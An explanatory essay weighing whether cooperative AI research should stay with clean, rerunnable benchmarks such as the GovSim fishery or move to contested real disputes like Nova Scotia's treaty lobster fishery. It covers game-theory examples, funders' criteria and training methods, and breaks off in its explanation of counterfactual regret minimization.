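# Should cooperative AI research leave clean benchmarks for ill-specified social settings?

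## Clean benchmarks and ill-specified social settings

Cooperative AI is AI research that tries to help humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave this definition and proposed cooperative AI as a field of its own. Its problems range from cars merging in heavy traffic to governments preparing for a pandemic. In all of them, the parties could do better together than they are doing now.

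Much of the experimental work uses games, partly because many of its agents learn by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward), and gradually shifts towards whatever has brought more reward. Nobody shows it the right action, so the reward has to reflect everything its designers want. Games make such rewards easy to produce. A game is a clean benchmark if it has fixed rules, known participants and an agreed numerical score, and if anyone can rerun it.

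The problems that motivate cooperative AI research rarely resemble clean benchmarks. An ill-specified social setting is a situation among people, or people and machines, in which the goal, the options or the parties are unclear or disputed. Researchers disagree about how much of their effort should go to such settings.

### Mixed motives and unclear problems

Game theorists sort games by how far the players' interests agree. In a common-interest game, such as two people carrying a sofa downstairs, whatever is better for one player is better for all. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so they have nothing to cooperate about. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues think most of life is mixed-motive, because even among bitter rivals, a third player usually gives some pair a reason to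 team up.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. In game theory terms, defection is the dominant strategy although mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff (Baumann, 2022, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*). The motives are mixed because both players prefer 3 each to 1 each, but each would rather be the one who gets 5 than the one who gets 0.

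The game is clearly specified, with two players, two options, four outcomes and payoffs that everyone can read. A family planning a holiday, by contrast, can have a badly specified problem even when their interests agree. They may all want a good time together but be unable to say what a good time would be, which places are worth considering, or whether the grandparents are coming.

Whether agents have common interests or mixed motives is a separate question from whether a problem is well specified, but people debating benchmarks often confuse the two. Someone who complains that AI research has spent too long on games like chess might mean that chess leaves no room for cooperation. Or they might mean that chess has an undisputed end, checkmate, and real problems don't. Using a suite of prisoner's dilemmas would address the first complaint but not the second, because those games are as well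 specified as chess.

Two papers from 1973 supply most of the vocabulary for describing ill-specified problems. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed conditions that a well-structured problem should meet, including a definite test for any proposed solution and a space that can represent every state and move. Simon found no sharp boundary between well-structured and "ill-structured" problems (even chess looked ill-structured to him over a whole game), and held that problems are rarely well structured until people formalize them. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called the problems of social policy "wicked". A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no clear point at which the work is finished, and its solutions can be better or worse but not true or false.

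Simon saw turning a messy situation into a tractable problem as a normal part of solving it. But Rittel and Webber thought that for social problems, the choice of formulation already settles much of what people are fighting about. A fishery is a good test of both ideas because researchers have formalized it and fishers still fight over it.

### A fishery as a benchmark

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which includes a fishery whose rules fit in a paragraph. Five agents, each run by a language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month, each agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public and the agents talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts twelve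 months, and each agent's reward is its own catch.

The group can catch at most half the stock and still let it recover fully, because 2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h* requires *x* ≤ *h*/2, where *h* is the current stock and *x* is the total catch. From a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 for each of the five agents. If one agent takes 11 tons instead, the remaining 49 double to 98, and the group can take only 48 the next month if the lake is to fill again. The agent has gained one ton and the group has lost two. If the five share that loss equally, the greedy agent loses 0.4 tons and comes out 0.6 ahead. If all five take 11, each gains one ton and then loses two, so the agents again face a prisoner's dilemma.

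The obvious score is the average return, which is the catch per agent over a run. If five agents each catch 10 tons a month, each ends the year with 120 tons and the group with 600. GovSim's efficiency measure is in effect the group's catch as a share of that 600. Piatti and colleagues also report how long the stock survives and how equal the catches are, because in their view no single number can measure performance in a game with mixed incentives.

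They took that view, and many of the measures, from an earlier commons game. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) had learning agents gather apples that grew back faster when more apples were nearby. At first the agents moved at random and did well. As they learned to harvest efficiently, they depleted the apples and ended up collecting less than half of what they had at first. Later they learned to "tag" one another, which removed the victim from the game for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at a time, the apples recovered, and the group's total return rose slightly above its original level while the agents attacked each other more and more. Judged by average return alone, that society would have seemed as good as the peaceful one at the start. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree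 to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Perolat and colleagues caught it because they also measured peace.

Other researchers can reuse a clean benchmark. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reran GovSim with newer models. It also used Japanese prompts to test whether the language's collectivist character would change how the agents behaved, and found no significant difference. *Social Priors* (2026) used the same lake, five places and twelve months to study what happens when one agent in a group has had prosocial or antisocial training. Anyone can compare these results, which is seldom possible with two studies of real fishing towns.

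### A fishery in Nova Scotia

In 1999 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld treaties of 1760 and 1761 under which 35 Indigenous communities in eastern Canada may hunt, fish and gather in pursuit of a "moderate livelihood". The court gave no details of what implementing the right would require. In September 2020 one of these communities, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, issued its own licences and began catching lobster outside the commercial season. Violence and destruction of property followed. The federal government appointed a neutral representative, Allister Surette, to talk to everyone involved. His report, *Implementing the right to fish in pursuit of a moderate livelihood* (Surette, 2021), describes a dispute in which nearly everything that GovSim fixes in advance is unsettled.

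GovSim's designers set its membership at five agents. In one experiment, four agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. With GPT-4o, the best model they tested in 2024, the share of runs in which the stock lasted all year fell from 53 to 33 percent. The model is long out of date, but the experiment's design is still relevant. The four could argue with the newcomer about how much it caught, but its right to fish was never in question, and it had no older claim than theirs. In Nova Scotia, the main disputes are about who has the right to fish and whose claim is older. Even the list of people to consult was contested. Surette spoke to more than 100 people, but most of the First Nations in Nova Scotia declined to meet him, saying they would want at least a co-chair or a second representative of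 their own choosing.

The lake scenario also leaves out rights. Any agent may take any amount up to the whole stock, and no agent has a better claim to a ton than another. Canadian law distinguishes fisheries based on Aboriginal or treaty rights from those based on a licence, as the Standing Senate Committee on Fisheries and Oceans' *Peace on the Water* set out in 2022. Indigenous representatives told Surette that their right need not follow the established seasons. Commercial fishers told him that they recognized the treaties and that everyone should fish in the same season. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) adds norms to a fishery adapted from GovSim, drawing on the United Nations' code of conduct for responsible fishing for norms such as honest reporting of catches. But those norms are settled before fishing begins, whereas in Nova Scotia the parties disagree about who has the authority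 to make them.

GovSim's equality measure doesn't account for need. It is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, computed on the catches. If five agents take 10 tons each, it equals 1. If four take 8 and the fifth takes 18, the lake is just as healthy but the measure drops to 0.84, whether the fifth agent is greedy or has three households to feed. The treaty right does depend on need, since the Supreme Court tied it to sustenance and to trading for what people in 1760 called "necessaries". A settlement that honoured it could well score lower on GovSim's measure.

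Rules in social settings can also change in response to the system. The fish stock in the benchmark's lake doubles every month whatever the agents say or do, but in Nova Scotia each attempted solution changed the problem that the next one had to solve. The government tried to make room for Indigenous fishers by buying licences from willing sellers, and commercial fishers told Surette that earlier programmes like this had driven licence prices far above normal, making it harder for other newcomers to enter the fishery. The Standing Senate Committee on Fisheries and Oceans later called the licence buying a failure and recommended transferring traps and quota away from non-Indigenous fishers.

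Finally, nobody is in a position to judge which answer is correct. In July 2026 a Nova Scotia judge dismissed a claim by a group of commercial fishers that the out-of-season fishery was unlawful. According to Global News' *Indigenous lobster fishing*, the judge found that the court lacked jurisdiction and that treaty rights are a matter for negotiation between First Nations and Ottawa. The group plans to appeal, according to The Canadian Press' *N.S. fishers plan appeal after court dismisses lobster treaty rights case* (2026). The group also maintains that the fishery has harmed lobster stocks, so the parties also dispute the biology, whereas GovSim's agents get the growth rule in their instructions.

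The lake is still a reasonable model of overfishing. The arithmetic of the eleventh ton applies to lobster too, and it is easier to study without the treaties. Perolat and colleagues called their own model reductionist but argued that it might reveal things other simplified models had missed. The external validity of such models, or how far their results hold under other conditions, remains uncertain. An agent that keeps the lake full for a year has shown restraint when it knew the growth rule and had no reason to doubt its partners' right to fish. It may or may not be useful when people disagree about who should take part.

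### From chess to agents with clients

The best-known successes of AI research on games came in zero-sum games such as backgammon, chess, Go and two-player poker. These suited early work because when both players use the strategy that is safest against the worst possible opponent, they are in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Around 2020, interest grew in common-interest games, notably the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. An agent could master these by self-play, training with copies of itself, and still be a poor partner for a stranger. Researchers therefore took up zero-shot coordination, the goal of working well with a partner the agent has never trained or played with. Research on mixed-motive games had been developing at the same time, and in 2021 DeepMind's Melting Pot collected many of these games into one suite. Language models then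 made it possible to include negotiation in ordinary language in the tests, as GovSim does and as Concordia, a Google DeepMind toolkit for text-based social simulations, does more generally. Dafoe and colleagues had expected machines to act on behalf of particular people. When each agent represents a person, those people's disagreements become part of the game too, including any disagreement about what the game is.

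There are four views on where the effort should go. The first is to move to social settings, which for the fishery would mean working on the dispute itself with the people involved. The second is to stay with clean environments and keep improving agents on problems like the lake, where researchers can tell whether the agents have improved. The third is to build social conflict into benchmarks, so that the simulated lake has rival claims and contested rules but anyone can still rerun it. The fourth is to test properties of agents one at a time, such as whether an agent keeps a promise about its catch, without having to decide what a good outcome for the whole fishery would be.

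## The case for moving to mixed-motive problems that involve people

Dafoe and colleagues argued in 2020 that machine learning research focused too heavily on games of pure conflict, which are rare among possible games and, they believed, rare in life. They added that trust, deception and commitment become problems only when motives are mixed, and that machines will often act for particular people while affecting others. They also worried that early deployment could entrench bad conventions.

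Some of these reasons favour work with people, such as fishers. Others favour only different games, and a researcher could accept those without working with people.

### How rare is pure conflict?

Dafoe and colleagues supported the claim about possible games by counting the games in a taxonomy that Robinson and Goforth had popularized. It covers games in which two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst, with no ties. Each player can rank the outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Relabelling either player's options doesn't change the game, so each game appears four times among the 576, which leaves 144 distinct games. In a game of pure conflict, one player's ranking is the reverse of the other's, so only 24 of the pairs qualify. These make 24 ÷ 4 = 6 distinct games, about 4 percent of the total.

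Even some of those six may allow cooperation, because rankings don't show how strongly each player cares. If A only slightly prefers an outcome that B hates, and B has some way to compensate A, both can gain from a deal.

But the same count includes only 6 games of pure common interest, in which both players rank the outcomes identically. The remaining 132 are mixed, so the count is as much an argument against Hanabi as against chess. The mixed games also vary widely. They include the prisoner's dilemma, but also 30 games in which both players have the same favourite outcome.

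The situations people face in life are not a random sample of this list, so the claim about life needs its own evidence. Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, had people report over a week on situations they had just been in with someone else. Members of 139 couples described 6,766 situations with their partners, and another 284 people described 7,248 situations with anyone. In both groups, people thought their interests corresponded with the other person's in most situations. They saw only slightly less correspondence in situations with strangers. Van Lange and Columbus (2021), in *Vitamin S*, looked at 728 situations with strangers from the same Dutch data and found that people had rated only 13 percent as more conflicting than corresponding.

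These ratings support Dafoe and colleagues' claim that pure conflict is rare. They give less support to Baumann's claim that most real-world interactions are mixed-motive, though they don't refute it, since a mostly harmonious situation can still contain some conflict. But Columbus and colleagues concluded that people who study cooperation should pay particular attention to situations with corresponding interests, which is close to the opposite of advising a move to mixed-motive problems.

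A defender of mixed-motive research can reply that an ordinary week of Dutch life contains a lot of housework and very few treaty disputes, but that the rare conflicts do the most damage. That seems largely right, but it means the case for this research depends on how much damage such conflicts do and can no longer appeal to how common they are.

### Promises, clients and conventions

Mixed motives also create obstacles that are absent when people share a goal. Two people carrying a sofa may doubt each other's strength, but neither has a reason to lie about which way to turn. Dafoe and colleagues contrast this kind of situation with a car, A, that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Car B might make room if A were sure to keep moving across, but not if A might stay in B's lane. If A cannot make a believable promise to keep moving, B has good reason to close the gap. Governments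 face the same problem when they agree to share medical supplies in a pandemic, because the temptation to break the agreement is greatest once the pandemic arrives.

An agent trained only with partners who share its goal has never dealt with one that has a reason to break a promise. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe a more general version of this problem in *AI Alignment*, a survey of research on making AI systems behave as people intend. If developers train a system alone and then release it among other agents, its environment will differ from the one it learned in, because the other agents also affect what happens. They propose including interaction with other agents in the training. This has a drawback when motives are mixed. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some cooperative skills are closely related to coercive ones. For example, an agent that has learned to recognize a bluff has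 probably also learned something about how to bluff.

The point about clients is perhaps the best reason to care about conflicts between people. Most AI alignment research concerns what Dafoe and colleagues call vertical coordination, which means aligning a machine's aims with its user's. Cooperative AI is mainly about horizontal coordination, among several parties whose preferences all count. Solving the vertical problem would not solve the horizontal one. Suppose every lobster fisher in Nova Scotia had an agent that shared the fisher's aims perfectly. The agents would still disagree about the fishing season, as the fishers do, and people without an agent would have to live with whatever the agents agreed on.

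The remaining reason is timing. Cooperation depends on vocabularies, norms, precedents and protocols that people inherit, and a poor one can survive because nobody gains by abandoning it alone. Dafoe and colleagues therefore wanted research to come early, so that the AI systems people deploy now would remain compatible with better forms of cooperation later. This is a good argument for studying conventions before they become entrenched, but a weaker one for adopting whatever researchers come up with first, since a mistaken early standard can become entrenched too.

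### What the citation counts show

Dafoe and colleagues tried to measure how far machine learning had neglected cooperation. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers into common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest. They then calculated, for several fields, the share of citations to multi-agent work that went to each category. Work on pure conflict received around 10 to 15 percent of these citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2 percent in economics papers and 4 percent in other multi-agent papers.

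The gap is large, somewhere between two and a half and seven and a half times, but Dafoe and colleagues call their method a rough proxy. A keyword can show that a paper mentions chess, but not whether the researchers cared about rivalry or just wanted a hard test for a search algorithm. The error may also differ between fields. An economist can write about pure conflict without naming a board game, so a word like "chess" could miss more of the work that economists cite.

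Citations are also an imperfect measure of neglect, because a citation to poker research could come from someone working on cooperation. Poker researchers developed counterfactual regret minimization, in which a program repeatedly adjusts its play according to how much better its other options would have done. Dafoe and colleagues themselves give the example of other researchers later using this method to improve performance in mixed-motive games.

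Still, it is plausible that by 2020 machine learning had focused on conflict more than neighbouring fields had. These keywords can't show whether it had also favoured clean benchmarks, because they sort papers by the players' interests. Papers on the prisoner's dilemma and on a real fishing dispute could both count as work on social dilemmas.

### What the 2020 agenda asks for

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues expected much research to focus on games of pure common interest and said that mixed-motive research would need to complement it. They thought both kinds of game would be "particularly fruitful" to study. People sometimes cite the paper as a call to abandon simple games, but its recommendations are more moderate.

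They also wanted training environments and tasks in which cooperative skills are crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable and measurable. A clean benchmark can meet all four conditions, but cooperative skills are usually hard to learn and measure in an ill-specified social setting. They said this preference came from being especially impressed by deep learning and reinforcement learning. They expected people who build social tools and platforms to have other ideas about how to make progress, better informed by real-world complexities. They also asked for a technically precise scope for the field, arguing that joint welfare is relatively well defined for any given situation and set of agents.

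So the agenda makes a strong case for changing the games and a more tentative one for going beyond them.

### Stronger calls

Baumann thinks that getting better at zero-sum games is unlikely to be the most promising route to mutual benefit, though Baumann grants that such games are usually easy to benchmark. Baumann wants researchers to reconceive artificial intelligence as cooperative, but still has in mind research on building artificial learners that achieve high joint welfare in social dilemmas.

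In their survey, Ji and colleagues report a proposal that cooperative AI should focus more on "socially realistic" environments, where very many agents, both human and artificial, interact in diverse ways. They cite Du (2023), *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning in a Complex World*, which is a one-page abstract for a talk. Du calls multi-agent learning in complex environments a critical area of research and lists work on scale, evaluation, human involvement and applications. Du doesn't use the phrase "socially realistic" in the abstract or ask the field to change direction. The survey's attribution is loose, which makes it weak evidence of a movement.

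Ji and colleagues also draw on a 2020 research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger to describe what the proposal would involve. Their list includes more realistic and open-ended environments, learning with more agents, and social institutions and norms as means of control. Most of this is work on better simulations. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) similarly urges alignment researchers and multi-agent researchers to join forces, and proposes that both groups study social dynamics in existing collaborative and mixed-motive environments. None of these works calls for giving up benchmarks, and those who want more realism mostly want it inside an environment that researchers control.

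### Kraus and the board game

The argument also predates deep learning. Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, sorted multi-agent problems along five dimensions: whether the agents share a goal or pursue their own, whether their designers can agree on rules in advance, how many agents there are, whether they include people, and how many resources communication and computation require. The method a researcher should use depended on where the problem fell along these dimensions.

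One of her examples was Web commerce. When the agents of two companies trade, their designers can agree on a protocol, and game theory is a good guide. When a company's agent sells to a person, the person will prefer an unstructured conversation, and it is harder to set rules beforehand. For such cases, Kraus recommended borrowing from the informal advice that social scientists give to human negotiators. She acknowledged that this advice was harder to apply because there was no formal theory to build on.

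She identified another difficulty that is still relevant. Game theorists usually assume that players already have preferences, but the designer of an artificial agent has to supply them. For a group of information servers deciding where to store data, she and her colleagues built a utility function (a formula that scores each outcome for an agent) from storage costs, retrieval costs and distances. This was laborious, but it was clear what a server's costs were.

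Kraus tested her ideas about unstructured negotiation in the board game Diplomacy, where players form alliances but nothing forces them to keep their agreements. Her program, Diplomat, had separate modules for planning and negotiating, which let it consider an idea privately before deciding whether to propose it. It played against people, using a restricted form of natural language, and showed an advantage over them. A game with written rules therefore included mixed motives, broken promises and human partners more than twenty years before the 2020 agenda.

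### What funders pay for

The work of Dafoe and colleagues led to the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a $15 million charity that has since taken a firmer position than they did. In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), the foundation told applicants that it thought the most important failures of cooperation happen when agents have different objectives. It was therefore "significantly less likely" to rate work on fully cooperative settings highly for impact. It also excluded work on aligning one artificial agent with one person.

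In June 2026 the foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google.org, in offering up to $10 million for research on the risks of large populations of AI agents that different parties deploy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* gives virtual marketplaces and workflows that span several organizations as examples of the testbeds they want. The research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, credits stylized games and simulated social environments with important progress but says that they have important limitations. The funders regard the shortage of realistic, reproducible testbeds as the first major bottleneck, and they set five criteria for new ones:

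- A testbed should be scalable to a realistic number of agents with suitably varied tools and knowledge.
- It should be high-fidelity, which here means capturing how the most advanced AI agents behave.
- It should be externally valid, so that researchers can say under which conditions of deployment they should and should not trust its results.
- It should be safe and secure enough for the study of dangerous collective behaviour.
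- It should be reproducible, so that researchers can compare methods.

GovSim's lake easily meets the last criterion but would have trouble meeting the first and third. None of the five criteria mentions people, though. The funders want fidelity to AI agents, with their tools, memory and economic constraints, and people appear mainly as those who deploy and oversee the agents. The call moves far from the prisoner's dilemma but still requires that others can rerun the test.

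Schmidt Sciences and its partners also take the argument about early conventions seriously. They note that the protocols agents use to communicate are spreading quickly and that their designers tend to put usefulness ahead of security. They conclude that researchers should test and strengthen existing protocols, because replacing them once they are widely adopted is harder.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's work on human cooperation comes much closer to a dispute like the one in Nova Scotia. Its *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* requires projects to use AI to directly address conflicting interests among groups of people. Summarizing documents for negotiators would usually not qualify, and neither would helping one person work with one machine. The stakes must be high, as in climate change, armed conflict or large-scale democratic decisions. Self-driving cars, which Dafoe and colleagues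 used as their opening example, are out of scope unless they serve as a test case for something more general.

Applicants must also state explicitly what they count as a beneficial outcome and the assumptions behind it. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests comparing results with what people achieve unaided, and strongly encourages applicants to involve subject experts and, where applicable, the intended users. A team trying to help settle the lobster dispute could find experts and users fairly easily, but it would be much harder to define a beneficial outcome before the work began, because the parties disagree about what a good outcome would be.

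### Important, neglected and perhaps not ready

Even if mixed-motive problems among people are as important and neglected as this view holds, researchers may not be able to make progress on them now. A field may neglect a problem because nobody has thought of it, or because people have tried and got stuck. Dafoe and colleagues give some evidence of the latter. They suggest that tractability may explain why zero-sum games received so much attention, and they attribute slow progress in parts of multi-agent research to the problems' inherent complexity. If they are right, the gap in citations partly reflects how hard the problems are.

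"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" argued in 2020 that machine learning had changed what was feasible, with rapid progress in image processing, language and reinforcement learning. It has proved right about language. Diplomat needed a restricted vocabulary to negotiate about one board game, whereas agents built on language models can now bargain about almost anything in ordinary prose. But somebody still has to say what the agent should try to achieve, which was Kraus's other difficulty, and fluent conversation doesn't settle that when the people concerned want different things.

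The conditions that Dafoe and colleagues set for a good task are a reasonable test of readiness. Fishing in GovSim's lake meets them, because cooperation there is crucial and hard enough for the models to be worth studying, agents can repeat the year any number of times, and the catches provide a measure. Car A's lane change probably meets them too, at least in simulation. The Nova Scotia dispute easily meets the conditions that cooperation be crucial and non-trivial, but there is only one such dispute, it has been in and out of court for decades, and nobody can restart it to see whether a different proposal would have worked better.

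The funders could reject a project as infeasible even if it meets their criteria for importance and neglect. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which gives the selection criteria for the 2026 call, requires applicants to show a market, coordination or incentive failure that commercial interests are unlikely to solve. Applicants must also show that their milestones are well defined and achievable, and projects can last at most two years.

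One reply is that if everyone waits for a tidy version of a social conflict, nobody will produce one. Waiting also does harm if bad conventions are spreading in the meantime. This is a good reason to fund some work on problems that aren't yet well specified, especially on how to study them, but a much weaker reason to move most of a field's effort there at once. Dafoe and colleagues seem to have thought so too. They used pandemics and nuclear war to illustrate what better cooperation could eventually be worth, and said that these would not immediately be the field's focal problems.

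## The case for staying with clean environments

Researchers can restart GovSim's lake, keep the fish and the five agents the same, and change one thing each time. They can't do this with the dispute in Nova Scotia, and much of the case for clean environments rests on that difference. People who make this case can agree that human conflicts matter more than games. They think researchers will learn more, and sooner, in settings where they can tell why something happened and other groups can check their explanation.

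### Changing one thing at a time

In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested one possible reason why two agents that have learned to cooperate might stop as training continues. Many learning programs contain an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. The two often share part of a neural network, so correcting the critic's predictions can also change what the actor does. The researchers made identical copies of actors that already cooperated and continued training them in three ways. Some copies had a critic whose corrections could alter the shared part of the network, some had the same critic with its corrections blocked from that part, and the rest had no critic.

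They also multiplied all the rewards by a constant, which changes how the agents learn but not their incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, two players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation if each values the next round at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2 as much as the current one. With payoffs of 50, 30 and 10, the threshold is still 1/2. So if cooperation breaks down more often when the rewards are larger, the incentives can't be the reason.

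In the main experiments, larger rewards made cooperation more fragile when the critic's corrections reached the actor. Cooperation was much more robust when the researchers blocked those corrections, and agents without a critic never stopped cooperating. The pattern disappeared under other training settings, where either all three kinds of agent kept cooperating or cooperation failed even without a critic. The finding is therefore narrow, but Hao and colleagues could find out how narrow by changing the settings and rerunning the experiments.

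Repetition also makes results more precise. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built DeepRole, a program that plays the board game Avalon. From 7,500 games among copies of the program, they estimated its win rate with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. With only 80 games in which it joined four people, the standard error was 5.5 points. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, they would have needed several thousand games with people to match the simulation's precision.

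Newer software has made it much faster to train agents in simulated games. Reinforcement learning programs used to spend much of their time moving data between the processor that ran the game and the one that did the learning. JaxMARL, a library for multi-agent learning, lets the game and the learning run on the same graphics chip, with thousands of copies of the game in parallel. In *Multi-Agent Craftax*, Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) used it for a survival game in which agents gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Four agents completed 250 million steps of training in 57 minutes on one chip. At that speed, a university group can repeat the experiment with more agents or different rewards. When Al Omari and colleagues added agents and rewarded each one separately, the agents collected food, water and stone at lower rates, which the researchers attributed partly to competition.

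SocialJax does something similar for social dilemmas, so games without a shared goal can also run fast. Hao and colleagues used a small dilemma of this kind, in which two agents harvest apples, but the apples stop growing unless someone gives up harvesting time to clean up pollution. Each agent would rather the other did the cleaning, so researchers can study free-riding without leaving clean environments.

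### A common yardstick

Shared tests also let groups that have never met build on each other's work. The statistician David Donoho thinks this is the main reason AI has advanced so quickly. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) describes "frictionless reproducibility", which depends on researchers sharing their data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and competing on a challenge with an agreed measure of performance and a public leaderboard.

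If one of these is missing, the process stalls. Entrants in the million-dollar Netflix Challenge had common data and a score, but they generally could not build on one another's code. Clinical researchers often share their methods but have to keep patients' records private. Researchers who share data and code without a challenge have no defined task, so others have less reason to rerun their work and try to improve on it. This last case is the most relevant to ill-specified social settings. A team studying the lobster dispute could publish every interview and every line of code, and the next team would still not know what counts as doing better.

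Donoho believes that machine learning could not have made its recent progress within a decade without these practices. That is hard to establish, because investment grew enormously over the same period and, by Donoho's estimate, the world's computing power has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began. Donoho has better evidence from earlier decades, when challenges repeatedly brought programs from poor to human-level performance on faces, fingerprints, voices and text without deep learning.

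A shared benchmark is only useful if it measures something stable. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they encourage gaming and that scores often fail to transfer to the real world. But he points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings transfer much better than scores. The models that did best on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also tended to do best on other collections. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

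If this held for cooperative agents, GovSim could help researchers choose between two training methods even if it couldn't predict how many tons of fish either would save in a real fishery. However, the evidence comes from image classification, where each photograph has a correct label. Hardt also warns that rankings become less stable when a benchmark combines many different tasks, so that even adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones. Combining GovSim's measures of survival, catch and equality into one ranking may create a similar problem.

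### What zero-sum games provide

The best measures of performance in games come from mathematics and apply to two-player zero-sum games. Dafoe and colleagues gave this as a reason such games were a productive place to start. A small example shows what these measures offer and how much of that is lost when the players' interests partly align.

A and B each take a boat to the north or south end of a lake. In one version, A is on patrol and B is a poacher, and catching B is worth more in the north. In the other, they are partners who need to meet to haul a net. A would rather meet in the north and B in the south.

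| Where they go | A gets | B gets as a poacher | B gets as a partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both north | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Both south | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Different ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the poacher case, if A always goes north, B will go south, so A should be unpredictable. Suppose A goes north with probability *p*. A's average payoff is 2*p* if B goes north and 1 − *p* if B goes south. To get the best worst-case average, A chooses *p* to make *v* as large as possible while satisfying both 2*p* ≥ *v* and 1 − *p* ≥ *v*. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently even when it is large. The solution is *p* = 1/3 and *v* = 2/3, so A can guarantee an average of 2/3 by going north a third of the time, even if B knows the plan. B can do the same kind of calculation and hold A to that average by also going north a third of the time.

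This is the minimax solution because each player has prepared for the worst. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is always a Nash equilibrium too. Some of these games have several equilibria, but their strategies are interchangeable. If A takes a strategy from one equilibrium and B from another, A's strategy guarantees A at least *v* and B's strategy limits A to at most *v*, so A gets exactly *v*. Researchers can therefore score an agent by its exploitability, which is how much the strongest possible opponent could gain from it and is zero for a perfect agent.

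An unexploitable agent doesn't necessarily win the most. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) observed in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that the winners of rock-paper-scissors tournaments never play the equilibrium strategy of choosing each option a third of the time. That strategy doesn't take advantage of anyone's mistakes, but it does provide a clear guarantee that no opponent can exploit it.

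Now suppose B is a partner. A's payoffs are the same as before, but there are now equilibria at both ends of the lake, with payoffs of (2, 1) in the north and (1, 2) in the south. If A follows the first and B follows the second, A goes north, B goes south, and both get 0, even though each has played an equilibrium strategy. In a third equilibrium, each goes to the end they prefer two-thirds of the time. They then miss each other on five days out of nine and average 2/3 each, which is worse for both than meeting at either end.

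A can still guarantee 2/3 by going north a third of the time, but that is a poor target when even B's preferred meeting place would give A 1. Which of two agents is better also now depends on the partner. An agent that always goes north gets 2 with a partner who gives way and nothing with one who always goes south. Gibson (2013) explains in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that, outside two-player zero-sum games, players' payoffs may differ between equilibria, and an equilibrium offers no guarantee once more than one player departs from it.

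Even a perfectly specified mixed-motive game lacks the standard for measuring performance that zero-sum games have. Its designer has to add one, for instance by deciding which partners the agent will meet. Researchers can still rerun the test and agree on how to compute the score, but they can't derive the standard from the game's mathematics alone.

### A method that travelled from poker

Counterfactual regret minimization, the poker method mentioned earlier, shows what can survive a move to other games. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced it in 2007. It works as follows:

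1. The program plays both sides of the game, choosing at random to begin with.
2. For each decision, it calculates how much better each action would have done than its current mixture of actions, given how the other side played. This difference is the action's regret. The program weights it by how likely the cards and the other side's choices were to lead to that decision, as though the program had been trying to get there itself. This is the "counterfactual" part.
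3. It adds the result to a running total for that action.
4. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their totals and ignores those with negative totals. If folding has −3, calling has 1 and raising has 3, it calls a quarter of the time and raises three-quarters of the time.
5. After many rounds, it takes the average of all the strategies it has used.

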